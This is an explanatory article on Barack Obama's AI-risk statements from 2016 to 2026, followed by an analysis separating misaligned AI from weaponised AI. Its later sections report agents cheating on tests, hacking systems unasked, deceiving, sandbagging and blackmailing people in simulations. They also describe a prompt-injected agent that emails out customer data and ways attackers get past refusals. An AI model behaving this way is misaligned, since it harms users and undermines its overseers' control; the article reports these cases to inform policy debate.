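# Barack Obama on AI risk, self-improving AI and democratic oversight

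## Obama's two AI statements of September 2026 and what prompted them

Barack Obama, a Democrat and US president from 2009 to 2017, made two statements about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in September 2026. On 10 September he answered a question on the subject at a private fundraiser in Manhattan, and on 14 September he published a longer statement on the social network X. In both he argued that AI could do great good and great harm, and that elected politicians have to help determine which happens.

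Obama holds no office, so his two statements changed no rules, but they carry political weight. The New York Times, quoted in Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026), wrote that the Democratic Party had no clear leader and that many in it looked to Obama for guidance. Midterm elections were less than two months away, and AI companies and their allies had put large sums into the campaigns. The Obama Foundation, his charity, had already published remarks in which he called for public oversight of AI and warned of disruption.

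### Four terms

A *frontier lab* is a company that builds the most capable AI models. The best known is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Others include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer largely by itself) that is asked to repair software until it passes its tests might delete the tests and leave the software broken. Worse cases were in the news in September 2026. In a statement on 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California cited reports of agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech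 Companies to Slow Down*).

*Weaponisation*, or misuse, means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. Examples range in scale from a fraudster who has a chatbot write a convincing email in a bank's name to an attacker who wants help with a biological weapon. In such cases the system may do exactly what its user asked. The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) distinguished the two dangers in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, writing that he worried less about AI wiping out humanity than about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans".

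*Recursive improvement* is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of building better AI systems, so that each generation can speed up the development of the next. For example, an engineer at a frontier lab might let a coding assistant write part of the software that will train the assistant's successor.

### From a resignation to a call for a slowdown

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI labs, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 10 September, OpenAI had published its own position, promising to work with other labs on voluntary safety standards, "with or without government support", and to press for international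 agreement on when and how development "should slow or stop".

The public alarm began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives", and warned that the leading companies were heading for a superintelligence that improves itself. *Barack Obama: 'I'm Not a Doomer'* (Gil, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Coxon added that this was no marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years.

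Coxon was reporting what colleagues believe and Hubinger was putting a number on a judgement, so neither statement is a measurement. They were hard to dismiss because both researchers knew the work from the inside and Hubinger was still employed there.

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace" the frontier. He argued that companies should slow down so that safety measures have time to catch up (Associated Press, *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). He proposed that the leading companies let in independent safety evaluators and develop common safety standards. According to Franzen, the essay also warned that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed in public, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not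 yield to an AI slowdown*, also lists Google's leadership among the supporters. President Donald Trump did not join them and attributed the warnings to "negative forces".

Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the major labs, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The agreement was also fairly loose. Altman's most definite promise, reported by Сизов (2026) in the Ukrainian-language *Обама закликає демократів мати «чіткий план» захисту штучного інтелекту*, was to give independent evaluators the kind of access that OpenAI's employees have. This is a *voluntary commitment*, a company's safety promise that no law enforces, and it concerns inspection more than speed.

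News coverage in these days often conflated misalignment with weaponisation. Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) attributed the fear of extinction to AI agents "going rogue" and hacking outside systems, which is misalignment. Its next sentence attributed Amodei's call to growing fears of "misuse".

### The fundraiser of 10 September

Obama spoke at the fundraiser two days after Coxon's resignation and two days before Amodei's essay, so his remarks cannot have been a response to the slowdown call. They looked like one because most people learned of them only on 13 September, when The New York Times reported them. Obama had, however, been in contact with the people who would make the call. The Times reported that he had offered to be a sounding board for AI executives and had spoken with both Amodei and Altman.

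Obama was speaking to donors behind closed doors. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, was on stage with him and asked how Democrats in Congress should approach AI. "This is something that is moving very fast in private hands," Obama replied, adding that "if we don't get on top of it, I think can be dangerous". If the country did get on top of it, he expected AI to be useful, for example by speeding up drug development to help cure diseases.

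The rest of the published answer is advice to his party. Once Jeffries was speaker, Obama said, Democrats should "put together a framework for a very public conversation". He wanted them to have plans for safety and for protecting children, and to think "in very concrete ways" about where jobs would be lost and what to do if many more people could not find full-time work. He urged the 2028 presidential candidates to bring "a very clear plan" as well. He also told the room that he was not a "doomer", a word he used again four days later.

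All of this comes from a partial transcript that Obama's office supplied. The quoted wording is therefore dependable, but it is a weaker guide to the whole conversation, because his staff chose what to release and the longest passage the Associated Press printed has a cut in the middle. Reuters paraphrased his advice to make AI a central issue, whereas Сизов, relaying the Times, presents the words about central priorities as Obama's own.

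Headlines then strengthened Obama's wording. The News International's *Obama urges democrats to build AI plan before it’s too late* (2026) reported his view as being that AI "is moving too fast in the hands of private companies". Obama had said "very fast" and linked the danger to a failure to act. "Too fast" implies a judgment about the pace that he did not make on 10 September, at least in the published excerpts.

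Jeffries responded in a statement that Obama was right about the need for decisive action, and accused Republicans of giving up their responsibility to govern. On the left, Sargent (2026) wrote in *The Real Reason Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI Is So Unnerving* that most Democrats had more or less the right position on AI but argued for it far too narrowly to convey what was at stake.

### The statement on X of 14 September

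Obama wrote the second statement for the general public. He posted it under his own name as a thread (a chain of linked posts), so readers can see his wording without relying on a newspaper or press officer.

The statement opens with the events of the weekend. Obama was "encouraged" that the leaders of the frontier labs agreed on the need to slow down, which he called "a good and necessary first step". By 14 September, then, he had endorsed a slower pace, which goes further than the published remarks from Manhattan. He was "even more encouraged" by a "growing recognition" of how much depends on how people handle the technology. Free Press Journal's *Obama Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of ‘Potential Catastrophe’ Without Regulation* reports that he wants AI governance to become a major focus of public discussion.

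He then wrote that he was "not an AI accelerationist who believes it will lead to some techno-utopia", or "a doomer who thinks it will inevitably lead to humanity’s destruction". AI might bring breakthroughs in medicine, energy and education, or it might instead bring economic disruption, wider inequality and catastrophe. He argued that the outcome depends on choices people are making now, and that the industry should not make those choices alone.

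In the same thread, Obama wrote that "Voluntary standards made by a handful of tech companies won't be enough." He asked Washington for "concrete proposals, laws and regulations" to deal with serious safety concerns, prepare for the effects on jobs and children, and spread the benefits widely. He also wanted the United States to "take the lead" in setting safety standards for the world, according to a USA Today report excerpted by Welborn (2026) in *Hmmm*. This approach is called *democratic oversight*, meaning control of AI development through elected bodies, public law and public debate rather than by companies alone. "We can't stuff AI back in a box," he wrote, but people can "collectively determine how it's developed and how it's used".

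Obama also drew attention to Project Blueprint, a new venture that aims to bring AI leaders and Democratic lawmakers together to work on policy. Jay Carney, Obama's former White House press secretary, heads the project. SV Angel, the venture capital firm of the Democratic donor Ron Conway, announced it the same day. Its launch by a technology investor is in slight tension with the demand that the industry should not decide for itself, though talking to companies does not mean leaving the decision to them.

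Free Press Journal reported that people saw the thread's line about voluntary standards as criticism of Trump, whose administration runs a scheme that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for security checks. That inference is reasonable, but the line is about standards that companies write, and it fits OpenAI's promise of a voluntary effort at least as well. Welborn, writing for the conservative site HotAir, inferred a motive, remarking that AI was exactly the sort of thing Democrats would want to control.

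### Does he want it both ways?

Obama rejected two labels, *doomer* and *accelerationist*, that come from arguments among people who follow AI closely. A doomer, often a pejorative term, is someone who thinks AI will probably or inevitably destroy humanity. An accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible and expects good results. Gil, writing for the technology site Gizmodo, was unimpressed that Obama rejected both labels. On the technology itself, he wrote, Obama "is trying to have it both ways". Gil grouped Obama with other prominent Democrats who call for government action while trying not to sound alarmist.

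The charge of hedging fails because Obama's two predictions are conditional and can both be true. Similarly, it would not be hedging to say that a new drug will save lives if regulators test it and may kill people if they do not. Obama describes doomers and accelerationists as each believing that AI leads to a fixed outcome, and he denies that there is one. He made the same two conditional claims, with the same disclaimer, to donors in Manhattan and to the public on X. Former vice president Kamala Harris, a fellow Democrat, took a similar position that Monday when she wrote that pacing AI development "does not mean giving up" on its life-saving uses.

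Gil's complaint still partly holds after this reply, because Obama chose definitions that almost anyone could reject. He defines a doomer as someone who thinks destruction will come "inevitably". By that definition, the two researchers who had set off the alarm are not doomers either. Coxon wrote that AI *could* kill everyone, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is compatible with a good chance that it does not. Amodei, who wants to slow down and keep building, would not count as a doomer either. Obama's self-description therefore separates him from the extremes but shows little about where he stands among the people in between, who disagree a great deal about how likely a catastrophe is and how much progress it would be worth giving up to avoid one.

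## What Obama said about AI from 2016 to 2025

In August 2016, during his last year as president, Obama said of AI, "If properly harnessed, it can generate enormous prosperity and opportunity." He also warned that it could increase inequality and suppress wages. He held to both predictions over the next nine years, but he came to think that the dangers were much closer, and he asked more of the companies that build AI.

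### The Wired conversation of 2016

The remark comes from a conversation at the White House with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and Scott Dadich, then editor-in-chief of Wired. Obama guest-edited the magazine's November issue and, according to MIT News, personally chose Ito to discuss AI with him. Wired published the conversation online on 12 October 2016.

Among security threats, Obama ranked the weaponisation of AI well above loss of control over the machines themselves. Futurism's *Obama*, an article that excerpts the conversation, quotes what he had told his national security team: "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile states and other groups using AI to break into computer systems. He saw this as familiar cybersecurity work that would get harder, because the attackers would be "a lot better now" and the defenders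 would have to keep up.

By saying "yet", Obama left open the possibility of the second danger, and elsewhere in the conversation he explained how he would deal with it. He said there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". He guessed that it might be three decades away, or five, if it ever came, and said "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, reprinted the passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

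This plan to watch and wait depends heavily on the timetable. It works if the warning signs appear early enough to leave a generation to respond. Seven years later, Obama told an interviewer that the timetable had been wrong.

He was more relaxed about AI's effect on work. He said most people were worrying about whether a machine would take their job, not about the "singularity", the point at which machines quickly surpass human intelligence. He was "on the optimistic side", he said, because earlier technologies had created new jobs and raised living standards. He added that highly skilled people did "very well in these systems" because they could use machines to extend their reach.

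Asked what government should do, Obama recommended heavy investment in research and "a relatively light touch" while the technology was at an early stage. As technologies "emerge and mature", he said, government "needs to be involved a little bit more" so that the rules reflect widely shared values. Asking for stricter rules in 2023 or 2026 is consistent with that position if AI had matured by then.

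### What his White House recommended

On the day the interview appeared, the administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a long study of AI policy by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council's staff wrote it after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses, so it is better evidence of the administration's thinking than of Obama's own.

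The study ends with 23 recommendations, most of them addressed to the government. It calls on agencies to hire people who understand AI, fund basic and long-term research, and demand evidence that a system works before using it to make important decisions about individuals. It also calls on the Department of Transportation to keep developing rules for self-driving cars and drones, and on the government to finish a single policy on autonomous weapons.

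The council did not call for a general law on how companies develop AI in any of its 23 recommendations. It preferred to regulate products such as cars and aircraft under existing rules, adapting them where AI created a gap. It also wanted a federal subcommittee to track milestones in AI and report to senior officials, which is close to Obama's idea of benchmarks. It asked companies to keep the government "updated" on their general progress, but did not propose a legal duty to do so.

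The council briefly described how recursive improvement might continue until machines exceeded human understanding or control, with extinction as the worst outcome. It concluded that such concerns should have "little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: fix the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems, and fund research on later ones.

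That argument is sound if general AI (a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks) is far off. If it is close, the two policies differ, because only a government that takes the fear seriously would have a reason to slow development. The council thought it was far off. In the letter that introduces the study, Obama's science adviser John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" within 20 years. The study itself mentions a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded saw at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040.

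Much of the expert advice that reached the White House was just as calm. In one of the public comments selected by MIRI, Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about "superintelligent AI". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and "high-school debate clubs". Even MIRI, which was far more worried, called the result "very promising", because the administration had acknowledged the debate and backed research on long-term risks.

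The council did consider misalignment on a smaller scale. It gave the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it finds no mess. The robot might disable its own vision so that it never sees any, or cover the mess with something opaque. The example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper whose first-named author, Dario Amodei, now heads Anthropic. Obama's White House was therefore aware of the basic problem of misalignment in 2016, but treated it as an engineering problem. The council then recommended that professional societies develop "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

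In December, the Executive Office of the President published a separate study of AI's effects on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). The researchers it cites estimated that automation threatened anywhere from 9% to 47% of jobs over the next decade or two. For comparison, the White House economists noted that shrinking and closing businesses already destroyed about 6% of jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more. They were clearer about which jobs were at risk, mostly those of "lower-paid, lower-skilled, and less-educated workers". A summary published with the study, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), gave drivers and cashiers as examples.

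The economists proposed that the government invest in AI, educate and train Americans for the jobs of the future, and help workers through the transition. This help would include stronger unemployment insurance and new wage insurance. If AI displaced a large share of workers, the government should also consider creating jobs. The economists wrote that "technology is not destiny," an idea Obama repeated almost ten years later when he rejected the labels of doomer and accelerationist.

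### The Decoder interview of 2023

Obama gave his fullest account of AI before 2026 on 30 October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Nilay Patel, the editor-in-chief of The Verge, interviewed him for the podcast *Decoder* about an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed a few hours earlier.

Obama began by recalling that in 2016 people had found AI promising but thought "we may be over hyping how quick it's gonna come". He said that even the people building large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) were now realising that it was moving faster, and might be more powerful, than they had imagined.

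Obama again put weaponisation first among the harms. He spoke of "somebody in a basement who develops a new smallpox variant", then of groups that use AI to hack into critical infrastructure. He added that, "maybe less dramatically", AI could work its way into children's lives as social media had.

A few minutes later, Patel remarked that people would soon be telling computers to do things and the computers would do them. "We hope they do what we think we're telling them to do," Obama replied. He called this "the alignment problem", as researchers do, and said that even developers "aren't entirely confident" about what their models are doing. In 2016 he had treated machines that escape control as a problem for his grandchildren, but in 2023 he gave "rogue programs going off and hacking into our financial system" as a reason to put demands on companies straight away.

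Obama called for frontier companies to disclose their safety protocols and the tests they use, and for someone independent to verify that the protocols work. He added that the companies admitted their testing might not be good enough yet. Disclosure would not fix the testing, but it would at least let outsiders find out how far it fell short.

He also wanted room for innovation. He told Patel that he would not try to "put the genie back in the bottle" and that he favoured guardrails around risks that people could anticipate. The rules would have to be flexible because the models were changing quickly. He used everyday examples to answer the view, common in Silicon Valley, that any constraint is bad: shoppers trust food because of safety standards, and anyone can plug in an appliance without fear of a shock. Some people had predicted that airbags would destroy the car industry, but engineers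 made them safer and costs fell.

The examples show that safety rules can help a market, but AI is harder to regulate. Engineers knew what a crash does to a driver and could measure whether an airbag helped. According to Obama, developers cannot yet say with confidence what their models are doing, so a regulator would have to write the standard before the science is settled. The flexible rules he insists on would partly address this, but rules that change often are harder to enforce.

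Patel asked whether the large companies wanted regulation only to lock out competitors. Obama thought some suspicion was justified, but he had found "some genuine humility" in his private conversations with technology leaders, and he argued that a disaster would be bad for their business too. One executive, whom he described as sober, had compared AI to electricity. These conversations are weak evidence of good faith, because the executives were speaking to a former president who was advising the White House on how to regulate them.

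Near the end, Patel asked whether Microsoft's Bing chatbot had flirted with him. Obama said it had not, but he had raised the matter with designers, who sometimes make chatbots seem human because it makes them "more magical". He thought of AI "as a tool, not a buddy", and compared it to a mirror in which people should not expect to find "some other consciousness". He wanted government to help teach the public what the models can and cannot do. His advice about how to treat a chatbot fits well with his fear of misuse, but less well with rogue programs, which no one controls.

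His view of work had changed the most. In 2016 he had expected skilled people to do well. Now he thought AI could write a research memo about as well as a second-year associate at a law firm, and he asked what young people should do if it wrote better code than "all but the very best coders". He admitted to "a little bit of naivete" during his presidency, when people said the way out of poverty was to retrain and learn to code, and his administration ran a programme called Computer Science for All.

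Obama said that if AI came to do even 10% of existing jobs better than people, the country would have to think about shorter working weeks and job sharing. It might also have to pay more for work that AI cannot do, such as nursing, teaching and childcare. He raised these ideas more as questions for discussion than as proposals, but they go beyond the training and insurance at the centre of his White House's 2016 plans.

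### His written statement and his part in Biden's order

Obama also published a written statement on the day of the order, which Santa Cruz Works' *Obama on Biden’s Executive Order* reproduces. It too begins with weaponisation. Obama wrote that nobody with an internet connection should be able to create a new strain of smallpox, "access nuclear codes", or attack infrastructure. He then discussed harms that "could end up being far more common", such as false information that erodes a shared basis of facts. He did not mention rogue programs, but he praised the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on misalignment, as one of several groups already tackling hard questions about AI.

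The order required developers of the most powerful models to share key information with the government, and Obama called it "an important step in the right direction". He also praised Biden for securing voluntary commitments from leading companies. In September 2026 he wrote that voluntary standards would not be enough. This is consistent with his position in 2023, when he already treated the promises as a start and wanted Congress to fund the work the order had begun, but his emphasis shifted from welcoming such promises to warning against relying on them.

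Obama had helped to make the policy he was praising. According to the ABC News story *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), he met AI executives and pressed them on national security, bias and discrimination. He also discussed regulation with congressional leaders, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, and talked about AI with Biden over lunch in June. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023) reported that Obama's and Biden's offices had confirmed his role. The Daily Beast, citing NBC News, reported that he also held video meetings with White House staff and helped lay the groundwork for companies to accept testing before they release a model.

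The word "draft" in the ABC headline suggests a larger role for Obama than the details support. They describe him as an adviser and go-between, and give no sign that he wrote any of the order's text. Nearly all the details come from the two presidents' aides, who had an interest in presenting the work as a joint success. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, was the only official who spoke on the record, and he called Obama's advice "critical". Zients knew the subject from Obama's White House, where he had co-signed the 2016 study of automation.

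On 3 November Obama followed the statement with a reading list of books, articles and podcasts on AI. EPIC (2023), a privacy organisation, welcomed the inclusion of a plan it had helped to write. The plan would require companies to prove that their systems are not harmful, which is a much tougher rule than disclosure. But Obama introduced the list as "a range of viewpoints", so including the plan does not show that he supported it.

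### White-collar work in 2025

In 2025 Obama gave more attention to office jobs. On X he shared an Axios article in which Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Sharing the article did not commit Obama to the forecast, which was one executive's estimate. At the Connecticut Forum, a series of public talks, he told the historian Heather Cox Richardson that AI was "not over-hyped". He remembered hype about the speed of progress as the experts' main reservation in 2016.

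Obama made similar points to young leaders in programmes run by his charity, the Obama Foundation. The foundation gives no date for these conversations, but one participant belonged to its 2025–26 European group. He told them that AI was already replacing coding jobs in Silicon Valley and might soon outperform some radiologists at recognising patterns. He expected more economic change over five to ten years "than I think the public fully understands". He suggested that they rally the public around a short list of issues: job losses, safeguards for AI agents, and watermarks that distinguish real from fabricated content.

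### What changed and what stayed the same

In both 2016 and 2023, Obama ranked people who use AI as a weapon as a greater security danger than AI that escapes control. He also remained optimistic about AI's uses in medicine and energy, and still believed that government should help direct the technology.

Obama's views changed most on timing. Once he no longer thought general AI was several decades away, he treated misalignment as a matter for current policy. His worry about jobs spread from drivers and cashiers to lawyers and programmers. He also called for firmer remedies, going from research and monitoring in 2016 to disclosure and independent checks in 2023.

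| Year | Occasion | Main danger named | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Wired conversation | Hostile actors breaking into computer systems | Research funding, a "light touch", benchmarks for general AI |
| 2016 | White House studies, written by staff | Safety and security faults in existing systems; loss of low-paid jobs | Tracking milestones, adapting existing rules, training, a stronger safety net |
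| 2023 | *Decoder* interview | Engineered smallpox and hacking, then rogue programs | Disclosure of safety protocols, independent checks, flexible rules |
| 2023 | Statement on Biden's order | Biological, nuclear and cyber attacks | Sharing information with the government, funding from Congress |
| 2025 | Post on X and Connecticut Forum | Loss of white-collar jobs | Public attention to the coming disruption |

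## Misaligned AI and weaponised AI as two separate risks

In the passages of his X thread that newspapers quoted, Obama asked for laws to deal with "serious safety concerns" but did not specify them. He came closest to separating misaligned AI from weaponised AI when he wrote, as Free Press Journal quotes him, that people can decide together "how it's developed and how it's used". Development and use match the two risks fairly well, because misalignment usually arises while a company is developing a system and weaponisation happens when somebody uses it. But this is an interpretation, since Obama was arguing that the public should have a say over the technology and could have used the same words about schools or jobs.

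Obama was even less specific at the fundraiser. In the excerpts the Associated Press printed, he asked for a plan "for safety" without saying whether the danger came from the AI systems or the people who use them.

Obama had been more specific on *Decoder* in 2023, when he named both home-made smallpox, a risk from weaponised AI, and "rogue programs", a risk from misaligned AI. Most of his other examples involve people who do harm on purpose, from the hostile hackers he warned of in 2016 to the "misinformation, deep fakes" he listed in his remarks for the Obama Foundation.

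### How each kind of harm comes about

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) analyses the threat from AI in terms of capability, intent and control. An AI system needs capability to do serious harm, whether it is weaponised or misaligned. With weaponised AI, a person supplies the intent, whereas with misaligned AI, nobody intends the harm and control fails.

Misalignment can begin in training. Developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the results and adjust the model so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. If a shortcut scores as well as honest work, training strengthens the shortcut, and the developer may not notice because the scores look the same. When a customer later gives the model a real task, along with passwords and tools, a shortcut that was harmless in training can damage a real network. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, points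 out that misalignment can "emerge organically" from training, with no attacker involved. The developer has the best chance of stopping it, during training or in tests before release. After release, it is up to the customer to limit what the agent can reach and check what it does.

Weaponisation begins with a person who wants to cause harm and needs access to a capable model. The attacker might open an account, steal one, or download a model whose maker has published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The attacker then has to get past the model's refusals, perhaps by splitting the plan into innocent-looking pieces or by posing as a security tester. This yields only information or code, so a hacker still needs a target with a software weakness, and someone who wants a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The AI company, the software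 maker that repairs the weakness, the supplier that checks DNA orders, and the police can each intervene at different stages.

### One cyberattack with two possible causes

Suppose a retailer asks an AI agent to finish a sales forecast by the evening, and some of the figures are in a customer database on a supplier's server. The agent finds an old password in an email, logs in and copies the whole database, though nobody asked it to break in. Now suppose a thief orders the same agent to copy the same database. The agent may type the same commands, and the supplier loses the same data.

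| Possible safeguard | The agent breaks in unasked | A thief orders the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Training by the developer | Can make the agent less likely to exceed its task | Can teach the agent to refuse, but the thief may disguise the request |
| Tests before release | Can reveal the habit | Can reveal the ability, but not who will exploit it |
| Limits on who may use the model | Little help, since the retailer is a legitimate customer | Can shut the thief out, unless the weights are public |
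| Limits on what the agent can reach | The retailer can withhold passwords and require approval | No help, since the thief runs the agent |
| The supplier's own security | A changed password stops the break-in | A changed password stops the break-in |
| Police | No one planned a crime, though a court might find negligence | Can arrest the thief |

Testing can help prevent an AI agent from breaking into systems without being asked, because the fault is in the model. A developer can set up a thousand simulated offices, leave a stray password in each, and count how often the agent uses it, then change the training and repeat the test. The retailer also wants the fault fixed, so it has good reason to report the incident.

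No test of the model can find the thief, because the intent to steal is the user's. A security tester hired by the supplier would give the agent much the same order for a good reason. Making the agent more faithful to its user would help the thief. A thief who meets an obstacle also looks for a way round it, whereas a model's bad habit, at least in a simple case like this one, stays the same while engineers work on it. Defence against the thief therefore depends on checking who is giving the order, fixing the weaknesses that attackers exploit, and catching the people responsible.

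Refusals also depend on the company keeping control of its model. If it publishes the weights, a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the company can't cut off access by closing the user's account. In *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, the news site Transformer considered the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, sensible because the model was behind the frontier and probably lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. The same reasoning would count against publishing a more capable model. The research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, keeping a dangerous model closed gives defenders about half a year to repair their systems before attackers can download something similar.

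### Evidence of misalignment

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios that test whether AI agents cheat on their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7, from Musk's xAI, cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

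The gap between the models is more informative than any single rate. The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, and one Google model cheated almost eight times as often as another. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available, so highly capable models do not have to cheat often. Developers can probably do a great deal to reduce cheating, although the rates alone do not show which training methods made the difference.

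The 0.8% rate can't be applied directly to an agent working for millions of customers, because test scenarios are not a sample of ordinary work. If it did hold there, even one run in 125 would add up quickly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against misreading tests like these. Researchers have documented models that lied, hid their abilities, sabotaged tasks and blackmailed people in simulations. In many of these experiments, they gave a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then added conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or an opportunity to escape oversight. The results show what a model may do under pressure, but are a poor guide to how often it would do so in ordinary work.

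Test results have nevertheless changed what a frontier lab released. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, as Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. In November OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which later cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios.

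Testing worked here roughly as it should. OpenAI found a fault before its customers did, held the model back and released a successor that did well in an outsider's test. But this is one favourable case, and OpenAI was judging its own model by its own standards. A company under more commercial pressure, or with weaker tests, might have released the faulty model.

### Evidence of weaponisation

Misuse is harder to measure, because the outcome depends on the person as well as the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory, randomly assigning them to use either AI models or only the internet. The tasks together represented the main steps of making a virus from its genetic material. Four of the novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%), a difference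 that was not statistically significant.

The result is only partly reassuring about beginners, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. In one task, growing living cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a gap that could be due to chance. When they pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which were well over a year old by December 2026, and it did not cover trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step.

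Anthropic has to judge each new model without waiting for a trial of this size. It uses two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for existing weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

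Anthropic's caution is compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners managed to do with older models, whereas the thresholds concern what newer models might help people do, including people with more skill. A model reaches a threshold because of its capabilities, which is a reason for stronger safeguards but does not mean that any customer has tried to build a weapon.

Cybersecurity is a more immediate concern than biology. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) wrote that existing models are "already capable enough to be useful to attackers" and can mount sophisticated cyberattacks. A model can carry out most of a cyberattack itself, since the work happens on computers, but someone who wants to make a biological virus still has to handle cells and equipment.

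### Cases that are both, and harms that are neither

Some attacks combine the two risks. Rescorla distinguishes between AI that misbehaves with no adversary present, AI that attackers use directly, and AI that does what an attacker wants because the attacker has fed it malicious input. Suppose the retailer's agent reads a web page on which a criminal has hidden an instruction to email out the customer list, and the agent obeys. The agent is misaligned because neither the developer nor the retailer intended this, and it is also a weapon because the criminal did.

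CNAS notes that a model under hostile influence may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools for detecting and limiting the damage work on both. An investigator who looks only at the agent's actions may be unable to tell which has happened. The repair still depends on the cause. More training may remove behaviour that training produced. If a criminal caused the behaviour, the developer can make the agent harder to fool, but should expect the criminal to try again with another web page.

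The distinction also depends on whose intentions count. When a thief persuades a model to help with something it was trained to refuse, the model does what the user wants but not what the developer intended. Most people would call this misuse, but for the developer it is also a failure of alignment. A more troubling case would be a company that secretly trained a model to serve its own executives against everyone else. The model would be aligned with its makers, and because the company would also control the tests and access limits, neither would protect the public.

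Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, lists catastrophic misuse, misalignment with loss of control, and the concentration of power among a few people as separate dangers. Power could become concentrated if bad actors use AI to turn democracies into authoritarian states, which is weaponisation on a national scale. It could also become concentrated through inequality so extreme that it creates a "permanent underclass and overclass", which could happen even if every AI system worked as designed and every user obeyed the law.

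Job losses can also happen without misuse or loss of control, as when an accounting firm buys a reliable agent and hires fewer trainees. Better alignment might speed up the losses, because employers have more use for a system they can trust. The remedies are taxation, training and support for workers, which have little to do with testing or security.

Slow changes in people's habits are another example. At a New York Academy of Sciences panel, Professor Dirks suggested, as a premise to examine and not a finding, that many of the most consequential risks are "slower moving, diffuse challenges" rather than rogue AI. Dr Slone of UL Solutions, a product safety testing company, was worried about people who treat AI as an "easy button" and accept its output without asking where it came from.

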